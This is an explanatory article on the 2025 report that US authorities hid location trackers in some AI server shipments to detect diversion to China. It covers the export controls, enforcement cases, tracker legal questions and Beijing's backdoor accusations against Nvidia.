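# Covert location trackers in export-controlled AI server shipments

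## What was reported in 2025, and the export controls behind it

On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to find out whether the machines ended up in China. An AI server is a computer built around several advanced AI chips. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro build and sell these servers, mostly with chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Since 2022, US rules called export controls have required a licence to send the most capable of these chips, or servers containing them, to China. The trackers were meant to detect diversion, which is the sending of controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed.

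A covert tracker is a separate device, hidden in or on a shipment, that reports its position to investigators. The method is old, and Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) describes a case from 1985, when US customs officers put a tracker in a crate from Hughes Aircraft. Tracking AI servers this way was new, and the story came at an awkward time. The month before it appeared, China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, which are hidden ways into a product that bypass its normal security. The White House and both houses of Congress had also proposed that AI chips carry technology to confirm where they are.

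### Two groups of sources

Reuters' sources were all unnamed and fell into two groups that knew different things. The first group was two people with what Reuters called direct knowledge of the tactic. Reuters did not say whether they worked for the government. They said the authorities used trackers only in select shipments that were already under investigation and that officials considered at high risk of diversion to China. The authorities used the trackers to detect chips headed for restricted destinations, and the results could help build cases against the people and companies that profit from the diversion.

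According to the sources, the agency typically involved is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Homeland Security Investigations, which handles smuggling cases for the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI may also take part.

The second group was five people who work in the AI server supply chain. They knew of trackers in shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and said the devices are usually hidden in the packaging. They did not know who installed the trackers or where along the route. Two of the five were resellers in China who dealt in export-controlled chips, and they told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted shipments for trackers.

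In the most specific account, two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller, more discreet ones inside the packaging and the servers. A third person told Reuters about images and videos of other resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers, and said some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Reuters did not say it had seen this material.

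The two groups of sources support each other only in part. People with quite different interests agree that hidden devices travelled with some AI servers, which is good evidence for a story with anonymous sources. The claim that US authorities installed the devices is weaker. It rests mainly on the first two people, because the supply-chain sources could not say who installed them. This uncertainty matters most for the large trackers on the boxes, which a freight company or an insurer might also attach to cargo this valuable. A small device concealed inside a server has fewer innocent explanations, but it also has the least evidence, with only two people's description of one shipment and a third person's account of some pictures.

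### What the agencies and companies answered

Reuters put the story to the agencies, to the companies whose products it named and to the Chinese government.

| Asked by Reuters | Answer |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department (parent of BIS) | No response |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Declined to comment |
| FBI | Declined to comment |
| Dell | Not aware of a US government initiative to place trackers in its shipments |
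| Super Micro | Does not disclose its security practices; declined to comment on any tracking by US authorities |
| Nvidia | Declined to comment; in another version of the story, said it does not install secret trackers in its products |
| AMD | No answer |
| China's foreign ministry | Not aware of the matter |

Nvidia's two answers come from different copies of the same text. In the full copy, the company declines to comment. In Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a shortened copy dated a day later, Nvidia instead says, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

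Nobody on the list confirmed or denied the practice. Nvidia's statement covers only what Nvidia puts in its own products, so it could be true even if an agency hid a tracker in a Dell crate. Dell spoke only of its own knowledge. One of Reuters' sources said that agents may tell a company about a tracker and get its consent if the company is not under investigation, but that they can also install one without the company knowing. Dell's answer is equally consistent with a tracker installed without its knowledge and with no tracker at all.

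### What remains unconfirmed

Reuters could not determine how often investigators had used trackers in chip cases, or when they began. The 2024 shipment is the earliest dated chip case in the story. If it was described accurately and the devices were the government's, the practice was under way before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Reuters also reported that month that the US had traced organised chip smuggling to China through countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It was unclear whether trackers played any part in that tracing.

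No US agency had confirmed the use of trackers when the story appeared, as The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* noted, and none appears to have done so since. The closest thing to confirmation in a court file is an affidavit of August 2025 in which one alleged smuggler tells another to check servers for a tracker. This suggests that smugglers feared trackers but doesn't establish whether agents used them. In a joint statement on the smuggling case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said the investigation had involved "proactive monitoring", a request for Nvidia's sales records and an on-site inspection, but did not mention trackers. Investigators rarely disclose covert methods, so the omission proves little either way.

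Several outlets ran the story, but they all relied on one Reuters report and so add no independent evidence. The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* is a second full copy of the Reuters text. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, and Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, retold it without new reporting and introduced small errors. Crouse wrote that all three agencies and China's foreign ministry had declined to comment, but the Commerce Department had not replied and the ministry had said it was not aware of the matter. Nusca wrote that there was about an even chance that the companies did not know about the trackers, but Reuters' source had said only that companies sometimes know and sometimes do not.

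### Trackers, implants and built-in checks

Windows Central distinguished the trackers, which are usually in the packaging, from backdoors or spyware inside the chips. The three work differently but are easily confused, and much of the later argument depends on whether that distinction holds.

- A **covert tracker** is a separate device that travels with the goods and reports where they are, and the server does not need it, or use it, to run.
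- An **implant** is hardware or software that someone secretly adds to a product in order to collect data from it or control it.
- A **location check built into a chip** is a function that the manufacturer provides, and that the buyer can know about, by which the chip helps to confirm its own whereabouts after sale.

The built-in check is one form of location verification, which also includes physical inspection. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes location verification as a way for regulators to determine where exported chips are. In May 2025, before the tracker story broke, a member of Congress was already preparing legislation to verify the location of AI chips after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

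The 2024 Dell shipment is the hard case for this scheme. A tracker taped inside a carton is plainly separate from the product, but a buyer who finds an unfamiliar device inside a server cannot tell at a glance whether it only reports its position or does something more.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), describes the original rule as covering computers as well as advanced computing chips. This is why complete servers are controlled, and why investigators care as much about Dell server shipments as about loose Nvidia chips.

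The export limits depend on chip performance. In 2022 they covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading chips for training AI models. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, but the 2023 revision covered those too. The company then designed a still weaker chip, the H20. Crouse noted that in the same week as the tracker story, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15% of revenue in return for permission to sell chips in China. Reuters also drew the contrast between the government's search for smuggled chips and its approval of sales of weaker ones.

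The largest relaxation came in 2026 and concerns the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, traces it to a 2025 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, after which Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200 to China case by case. The arrangement also put a 25% tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

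The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions on the licences. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a product that it ships to customers for use in the United States. It may not take factory capacity away from American orders to fill Chinese ones. The final recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

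Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as an American licence, and both governments decided case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licences. Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each by November, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason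 and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

A server's legal status depends a good deal on the date. The servers in the August 2025 affidavit contained H200 chips. A year later, ByteDance could lawfully import the same chip if both governments agreed. The relaxed rules did not cover Nvidia's newer, faster chips.

### Buyers and data centres outside China

The controls target China, but much of the law now concerns other places. A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates this requirement to November 2023. BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, after a policy change left companies unsure whether it still applied.

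The uncertainty came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months without settling what would replace it. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that removed most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

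Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the final customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS said it chose these five countries because of the risk of diversion.

The other change covers chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its models there over the internet. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 750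 H200 chips. A tracker would not reveal a problem in such a case, because the servers are at the location given in the paperwork.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS investigates suspected violations, inspects buyers' premises abroad and imposes fines, while the Justice Department brings criminal charges. In the Megaspeed case, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead on the criminal side. The two departments counted seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

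Other accounts of the Commerce Department's record are much more critical. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), also from Reuters, described the department as "scrambling" to look tough with the November rule after reports that it had ignored smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing cases, and a source said the department's own investigators had turned to the FBI. If that is accurate, the list of agencies in the tracker story may reflect friction within the government as well as cooperation.

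### The usual route to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, he said that Nvidia had deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop the trade alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). CSET calls the diversion of AI chips "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown.

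In a typical diversion, a US server maker sells to a reseller or another company that looks like a legitimate customer, and the servers are shipped to Southeast Asia. There, or earlier in a warehouse, someone changes the labels or packaging, and the servers go on to China under a different description. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes versions of this pattern in five federal prosecutions with a total of fourteen defendants. In one, the buyer on paper was a property firm that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In another, the shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with documents that appeared valid.

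Those documents show why investigators might want a tracker. Prosecutors in that case said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not require a licence at the time, so an officer at an American port could have opened the crate, compared it with the forms and found nothing wrong. The evidence of a crime lay in the next leg of the journey, outside the United States, where American agents depend on foreign governments or on a device that keeps transmitting its location.

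Some of those governments have begun to act. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in 2025 for shipments of American AI chips. News came in October 2026 that it had stopped servers worth $12.2 million. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, the servers had arrived from one Asian country, falsely declared as electrical components, and were due to leave for another. The route does not always run through Southeast Asia. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China.

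Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for the first leg to Malaysia or Singapore unless the customer is American. BIS can now question a buyer before the servers leave, which it could rarely do when Reuters' sources described the trackers. A false customer can still lie on the application, and a licensed shipment can still be diverted after delivery.

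## The case for trackers as ordinary law enforcement

An investigator who suspects a shipment of AI servers, but sees only valid-looking paperwork, can stop it at the port or let it leave. Stopping it keeps the chips out of China, but the investigation may get no further than the company that signed the forms. If the suspicion was wrong, an honest buyer has lost a delivery worth millions of dollars. If the shipment leaves without a tracker, agents lose sight of it just before the likely crime. With a tracker, they can learn which addresses the goods pass through.

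A tracker also intrudes less than many other investigative tools. It records no calls, reads no messages and copies nothing from the server. It checks whether the goods are going where the exporter told the government they would go. An honest company loses little from that check, provided that officials use trackers only on suspicious shipments, as Reuters' anonymous sources said.

### A tool from the 1980s

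US investigators had tracked aircraft parts and other controlled exports for decades before they turned to AI servers, according to Maritime Professional's copy of the Reuters story. In 1985, the US Customs Service, with a search warrant, intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft, an American aerospace company, at a Houston airport and installed a tracker.

Reuters took these facts from a court decision it did not name. Its summary leaves out where the crate went, whom the government prosecuted and whether anyone challenged the tracker in court. The Hughes case is good evidence that the practice is old, but it does not support installing a tracker without a warrant, because the customs officers had one.

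Customs used similar methods on aircraft. According to GAO's *Electronic Surveillance*, a mid-1990s report by Congress's auditors, the agency had installed electronic surveillance equipment on private and other non-airline planes 57 times. Customs gave the auditors details of only six cases, because courts had sealed the others or the files held confidential information. The secrecy around the AI server trackers is not unusual by that standard.

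### How a cargo tracker works

A cargo tracker needs a way to find its position, a radio to send that position to investigators, and a battery. The first police trackers, known as beepers, gave out a radio signal on a known frequency but did not calculate a position, so agents had to stay close enough to pick up the signal and follow it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tracking Devices Manual* (2018), written in 2009 and released after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the devices that came next. Many calculate their own position from satellite signals. At the time of writing, GPS devices were accurate to about 100 feet, and cheaper ones that relied on weather satellites to about half a mile. Many send their readings as text messages over the mobile phone network and store them when out of coverage. Some can also report a physical event, such as someone opening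 the package.

Buildings weaken satellite signals, so a tracker indoors may give a less accurate position or none. Servers spend much of their journey in warehouses and aircraft holds, so the record of a trip is likely to be a series of positions with gaps between them.

The battery forces a further compromise between how often a tracker reports and how long it lasts, because every position reading and every message uses energy. A battery that can power 1,000 reports would last about six weeks with hourly reports, or more than two and a half years with daily ones, ignoring the power the device uses while idle. Hourly reports could reveal a short stop at a warehouse where someone changes the labels. Daily reports might miss that stop, but the device could still be working when the server reaches a data centre months later. A bigger battery allows both frequent reports and a long life, but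 it makes the device easier to find. This compromise could explain why the 2024 Dell shipment reportedly carried trackers of two sizes.

### What the record can prove

A tracker's record shows where the device was and when. Prosecutors must also show that the device was still with the servers, since a tracker on a discarded box reveals only where the box went. If they can, the record may contradict the export paperwork. For example, the forms might list a customer in Malaysia while the tracker's last ten reports came from Shenzhen.

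The record does not show who ordered the move or what that person knew. A criminal conviction under the export-control law requires proof of a willful violation, and knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove, according to Export Law Blog. In one case the blog discusses, agents investigated a company called GEA over alleged shipments of pressure indicators and radio mounts to Singapore. The main evidence of knowledge in their affidavit was an earlier visit to the company under a programme that informs exporters about licensing rules.

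In the August 2025 chip case, the message telling someone to check servers for a tracker could serve the same purpose. It added, "you must look for it carefully", and a defendant who received that instruction would have some difficulty claiming to have thought the shipment was routine.

A tracker's location also does not show who is using the chips over the internet, or whether a buyer in China has a licence. Trackers may be more useful in civil cases, because BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving that the company knew about the violation.

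### When agents need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts generally treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable unless it falls within a recognised exception, such as consent. In tracker cases, courts look separately at how agents installed the device and how they monitored it.

The Supreme Court first ruled on trackers in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers investigating illegal drug-making had hidden a beeper in a drum of chloroform, with the seller's consent, before a suspect bought it. They followed the drum by car, lost sight of it when the driver took evasive action, and used the beeper to find it again near a remote cabin. The Court held that this was not a search, because people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements and officers could in principle have followed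 the whole journey by eye. It stressed that nothing in the record showed officers using the beeper to learn what happened inside the cabin.

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents did monitor a beeper indoors. The defendants had ordered fifty gallons of ether from a government informant, who let police hide a beeper in one of the cans, as the Federalist Society's summary explains. The Supreme Court approved the installation because the can still belonged to the informant and the beeper did not meaningfully interfere with the buyers' property once they had it. But the Court held that the agents conducted a search when, without a valid warrant, they used the beeper to confirm that the ether was inside a private house and had stayed there.

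The ether had also passed through a commercial storage building. The beeper showed only that the ether was somewhere inside, not which locker held it, so the Court found no search of the locker. The Court also let prosecutors use the evidence that agents had gathered lawfully, which was enough to support the later warrant for the house.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents attached a GPS device to a suspect's vehicle and monitored it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, the majority because the agents had physically intruded on private property to gather information. The majority left *Knotts* and *Karo* in place because agents in those cases had installed a beeper with the owner's consent before the suspect took possession.

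For AI servers, the legal case for a tracker therefore depends largely on who owned the machine when agents installed it. If Dell still owned the server and consented, *Knotts* and *Karo* favour the government. If a reseller owned it and nobody consented, the case looks more like *Jones*. The sales contract decides when ownership passes, which may be at the factory, at the airport or on delivery. *Karo* would also offer weaker support for a tracker that drew power from the server or affected how it ran, because that ruling relied on the beeper being harmless while it sat in the can.

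### Administrative approval and judges' warrants

One of Reuters' sources said that export agents sometimes install trackers with administrative approval and sometimes with a judge's warrant. The source did not explain who gives administrative approval, but it is presumably a senior agency official. Internal approval can stop agents from acting on a whim, but it is enough only when they have the owner's consent or another exception to the Constitution's warrant requirement applies.

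In its manual, the Justice Department answers "Possibly" to the question of whether agents need a court order to track a vehicle. That answer predates *Jones*, which the department later flagged in a red alert at the top of the chapter. The department withheld from the public the chapter's detailed advice on when to seek a court order.

To get a tracking warrant, an agent must show a judge probable cause, which means a fair probability that tracking will produce evidence of a crime or serve another purpose the rules allow. *Tracking Warrant*, a recent copy of the standard federal form from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, also lets the judge authorize agents to enter private property without the owner's knowledge to install, maintain or remove the device. With that authorization, agents can lawfully put a tracker in a company's shipment without telling the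 company.

According to an FBI article, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has included a procedure for tracking-device warrants since December 2006. Agents apply in the district where they will install the device. They have ten days to install it, normally in daytime, and may monitor it for up to 45 days unless a judge grants an extension. The 45 days begin when the judge issues the warrant, so if a server waits three weeks for a flight, almost half the period has passed before it leaves the country. Within ten days after the tracking ends, agents must notify the person whose property they tracked. A judge can delay that notice, usually by 30 days at first and then by up to 90 days at a time.

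A warrant makes the evidence easier to use in a criminal case, as Reuters' source noted. A judge has already reviewed the grounds for the search, so the defence has to show what was wrong with the warrant. Without a warrant, prosecutors have to justify the search. Courts may also admit evidence from a defective warrant if the agents relied on it in good faith.

An export case from the 1980s shows how much evidence the government can lose when agents act without authority. In *United States of America v. George Whiting, and Theodore Whiting*, Judge Pregerson (1986) reviewed a Commerce Department agent's search of packages of microcircuits and other electronic components that a Sacramento company was mailing to Switzerland. The agent, who was two months into the job, had obtained warrants, but Commerce agents did not then have the authority to obtain them or to search goods at the border. The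 appeals court excluded the packages from evidence and refused to excuse the mistake as one made in good faith. Prosecutors also lost the company's business records, because they had conceded that the search of its offices depended on the packages.

The Supreme Court has since widened the good-faith exception, and Congress has given Commerce agents much broader powers.

### Search powers at the border

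Congress authorised Commerce agents to execute warrants in 1985, during the Whiting case. A 1997 amendment to the U.S. Code allowed the Commerce Secretary to seize goods being exported illegally. The most important change was a 2018 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls. It lets the department inspect, search, detain and seize controlled goods, investigate abroad and run undercover operations.

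A Bureau of Industry and Security regulation applies these powers to freight companies' premises, warehouses, factories and ports, and covers monitoring shipments as well as searching them. Neither the law nor the regulation mentions hiding a device in the goods. When officials take a sample for analysis, the regulation requires them to notify the exporter and the recipient by letter and leave a copy in the container, but it has no such rule for when they add something. The regulation also requires all enforcement to comply with the Constitution, including the recognised exceptions to the warrant requirement.

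One of those exceptions is the border search, which lets officers search goods crossing the border without a warrant or probable cause. Judge Clement (2005), in *United States of America versus Kolawole Odutayo*, confirmed that this applies to exports. A customs inspector at Houston's international airport noticed that sixteen boxes belonging to one passenger lacked an export declaration. The inspector opened them and found more than 2,700 music and video discs that the passenger had obtained by fraud. The trial court decided that the inspector had no reasonable suspicion but still allowed the evidence. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Texas, upheld that ruling.

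Courts have also upheld border searches of things far more private than a server shipment. In a case reported in Export Compliance Daily's *1st Circuit Says CBP Had Reasonable Suspicion Chinese National Violated Export Laws* (2023), agents lawfully searched a traveller's electronic devices without a warrant because they reasonably suspected illegal exports of marine instruments to China. *Rethinking Corporate Travel Rules After Device Search Cases* (Hanna and Raymond, 2026) describes a more recent ruling on warrantless stops at Dallas-Fort Worth airport that again confirmed the government's broad powers.

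Unlike these searches, a tracker keeps collecting information after the goods have left the border. That difference decided *United States v. Ignjatov* (2018), described in *Welcome to the United States*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Agents in Michigan attached GPS devices to a truck and its trailer as they entered from Canada, then tracked them to Los Angeles without a warrant. The government argued that this was a border search. The federal trial judge in California disagreed, reasoning that the concerns behind border searches fade once a vehicle has left the border, while tracking it seriously intrudes on the driver's privacy.

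*Ignjatov* does not bind courts in Texas, and a judge might treat exported servers differently because nobody travels in a crate and the government's interest in an export lasts until the goods reach the declared customer. The Notice & Comment post left open whether agents who find contraband at the border may hide a tracker in its container. AI servers are a harder case than drugs because they may be legal when they leave the country and become evidence of a crime only if someone diverts them.

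### A crate from Texas to Malaysia

Suppose a Texas manufacturer sells a crate of AI servers to a reseller in Malaysia, under a licence that names a Malaysian data centre as the final user. BIS suspects that the reseller will send the servers to China.

The simplest legal basis for installing a tracker at the factory is the manufacturer's consent. If the manufacturer still owns the servers, agents can rely on *Karo* and install the tracker without a warrant. If the manufacturer is a suspect, agents would need a warrant that also lets them enter the building. Consent is a weaker basis if the reseller has already taken ownership, because the manufacturer would then be consenting to a device in someone else's property.

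On the road to Houston, agents who installed the tracker lawfully can follow the crate without further permission. In 1984, Chief Judge Clark of the Fifth Circuit upheld customs officers' use of a signal from a suspect's aircraft in public airspace. The officers had recorded the signal after their warrant required them to remove the device, but the court held that this breach did not make the monitoring unconstitutional. If agents attached the tracker to the haulier's truck instead of the crate, *Jones* would apply and they should have a warrant or the haulier's consent.

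At the airport, officers can open the crate without any particular suspicion. It is unclear whether they can also install a tracker there without a warrant. *Odutayo* supports opening the crate and *Ignjatov* counts against tracking it without a warrant, but neither case involved a tracker in an export. The officers in the Hughes case avoided the question by getting a warrant first.

After the plane lands in Malaysia, the reseller can probably claim little protection from the US Constitution. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover US agents' search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. An American owner would keep some protection abroad, although some appeals courts have required only that such a search be reasonable, even without a warrant.

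It is also unclear whether an American tracking warrant applies abroad. Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, quotes a 1986 statute that lets a court authorise tracking outside its jurisdiction if agents install the device inside it. Neither the statute nor Rule 41 specifies whether this includes foreign countries. Malaysia may also object to an American device operating on its territory.

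The crate next enters a private warehouse. In the United States, *Karo* would let agents learn which commercial building held the crate, but they would need a warrant to track it to a particular locked unit. A Malaysian company probably could not invoke that warrant requirement for a building in Malaysia. An American tenant might try, but the courts have not settled how *Karo* would apply.

If the tracker's next signal comes from Shenzhen, agents have strong grounds to think someone has broken the licence terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security can order illegally exported goods returned to the United States, but it has little power to force a buyer in China to comply.

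The reseller is a more realistic target. According to a U.S. Department of Justice bulletin, US export laws cover goods exported from the United States, and foreign middlemen have often exposed themselves to prosecution by contacting American companies and lying about a purchase. The reseller's false statement about the data centre would be central to a case against it, and the tracker's record would help prove the statement false.

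If agents had a warrant, they would eventually have to notify the owner of the servers. Rule 41 does not require notice when they relied only on consent or administrative approval, so the reseller might not learn of the tracker until trial, if at all.

### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties groups mainly object to tracking without a judge's approval. After the *Ignjatov* ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the Department of Homeland Security to obtain its policies on warrantless trackers at the border. Courthouse News reported that the department had failed to respond to two earlier requests for the documents.

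A senior official at Homeland Security Investigations, one of the agencies in the 2025 tracker story, had already described part of the policy in court testimony, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in *Feds to judge* by the privacy blogger Dissent (2018). The official said that officers could track a car entering the country for up to 48 hours without a warrant or any specific suspicion. They could track aircraft, trucks and other commercial vehicles with no time limit, because the agency believed the owners had much less expectation of privacy. An agency that takes this view of trucks, which carry drivers, is unlikely to think it needs a warrant to track a crate.

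The *Ignjatov* judge was worried about what a record of someone's movements reveals about that person. Supporters of the trackers can reply that a server's movements mostly reveal how a business ships its goods. This reply is good while the server is in transit, but weaker if a hidden device keeps transmitting from an innocent buyer's premises.

Warrants would answer most of the objection. If agents do track only shipments already under investigation, they should often have enough evidence to persuade a judge. The difficult cases are those where agents have a hunch but not probable cause, which is also when they are most likely to be tracking an honest buyer.

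In *Jones*, the Court held that attaching the GPS device and using it to monitor the vehicle was a search. It did not consider whether the search might have been reasonable without a warrant, because the government had not raised that argument in the lower courts. This left room for the dispute over border searches. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats *Jones* as establishing that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent to track a chip shipment. That is sound advice for an agent, but it goes further than the Court's decision.

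### The free-trade objection

Reason's larger complaint is that the export controls themselves have failed to slow Chinese AI. It cites a growing black market in chips and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with less advanced hardware. It also argues that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. On this view, the trackers are a sign that the policy is not working.

The black market is weak evidence that the controls should be abandoned, because smuggling could also be a reason to enforce them better. The claim about Chinese self-sufficiency is more serious, but it concerns what the law should be. While the controls remain in force, putting trackers on a few suspicious shipments burdens lawful trade less than a broad licensing rule like that of November 2026, which also applies to honest customers.

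Reason also points to the government's 2025 revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD. The deal weakens the government's case, because it is hard to call a sale a threat to national security and then take a share of the proceeds. Officials can answer that licensing lets them decide which chips go to which customers, and that smuggling takes that decision away.

Secret tracking has a commercial cost of its own, even if agents rarely use it. An honest foreign customer cannot tell whether a particular American server contains a tracker, so may prefer a supplier from another country.

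## How Beijing read the trackers

On 15 August 2025, within two days of the Reuters story, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a commentary that linked the trackers to the "instincts of a surveillance empire" and warned that customers might turn away from American chips. China's foreign ministry told Reuters only that it was not aware of the matter.

Beijing's dispute with Nvidia over backdoors became public two weeks before the tracker story. It grew out of American proposals to build tracking into chips.

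### From the May proposals to the July summons

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. That month, Representative Bill Foster separately proposed that Nvidia build tracking functions into its chips, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). In late July, the White House also called for location checks in its AI Action Plan.

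In April, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. It lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia.

Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reported that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and hand over supporting material. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates the regulator's statement, notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The regulator did not fine Nvidia or ban the chip.

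According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese state media, the regulator said it was concerned mainly because American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking functions before export, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking technology was "already mature". CTV News reported in *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* that the regulator also worried that someone could turn the chips off remotely.

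Neither reason is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. If lawmakers were still calling for a tracking requirement, chips probably did not have the function already. A technology can also be mature without being built into a particular product. Nvidia developed the H20 after the export rules of late 2023, long before the May proposals. The regulator had more reason to worry about the future, because a new American law could require Nvidia to change later chips or the software that runs on existing ones.

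### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch is a function that lets an outsider disable a product remotely.

Nvidia published the post in both English and Chinese, and also used it to urge American policymakers to drop their proposals for hardware controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company argued that a hidden control is a permanent weakness because a hacker who discovers it can use it, not just the government that asked for it. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip promoted by the US National Security Agency that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper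 with the system.

Nvidia also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, because a phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it, while a buyer would not control a kill switch built into a chip. The company did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

Nvidia's denial was categorical, and the company would have a great deal to lose if it proved false. But there was only the company's word for it. Nvidia recommended independent validation as part of good security but cited no independent test of the H20.

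### Who spoke for the Chinese government

Some foreign headlines attributed state-media commentary to "China", which made the official reaction to the trackers look stronger than it was. Reuters' *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025) has a headline of this kind, although its first sentence correctly attributes the phrase to Xinhua. The main statements of July and August 2025 were these:

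| Date | Speaker or outlet | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Cyberspace Administration of China | Alleged backdoors | Official |
| 1 August | Meng Fanzhe, on a People's Daily social media account | Alleged backdoors | Commentary |
| 7 August | Foreign ministry | US charges against two alleged chip smugglers | Official |
| 10 August | Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television | Alleged backdoors | Commentary |
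| About 12 August | Global Times | Whether backdoors are feasible | News feature quoting experts |
| 13 August | Foreign ministry | Trackers | Official |
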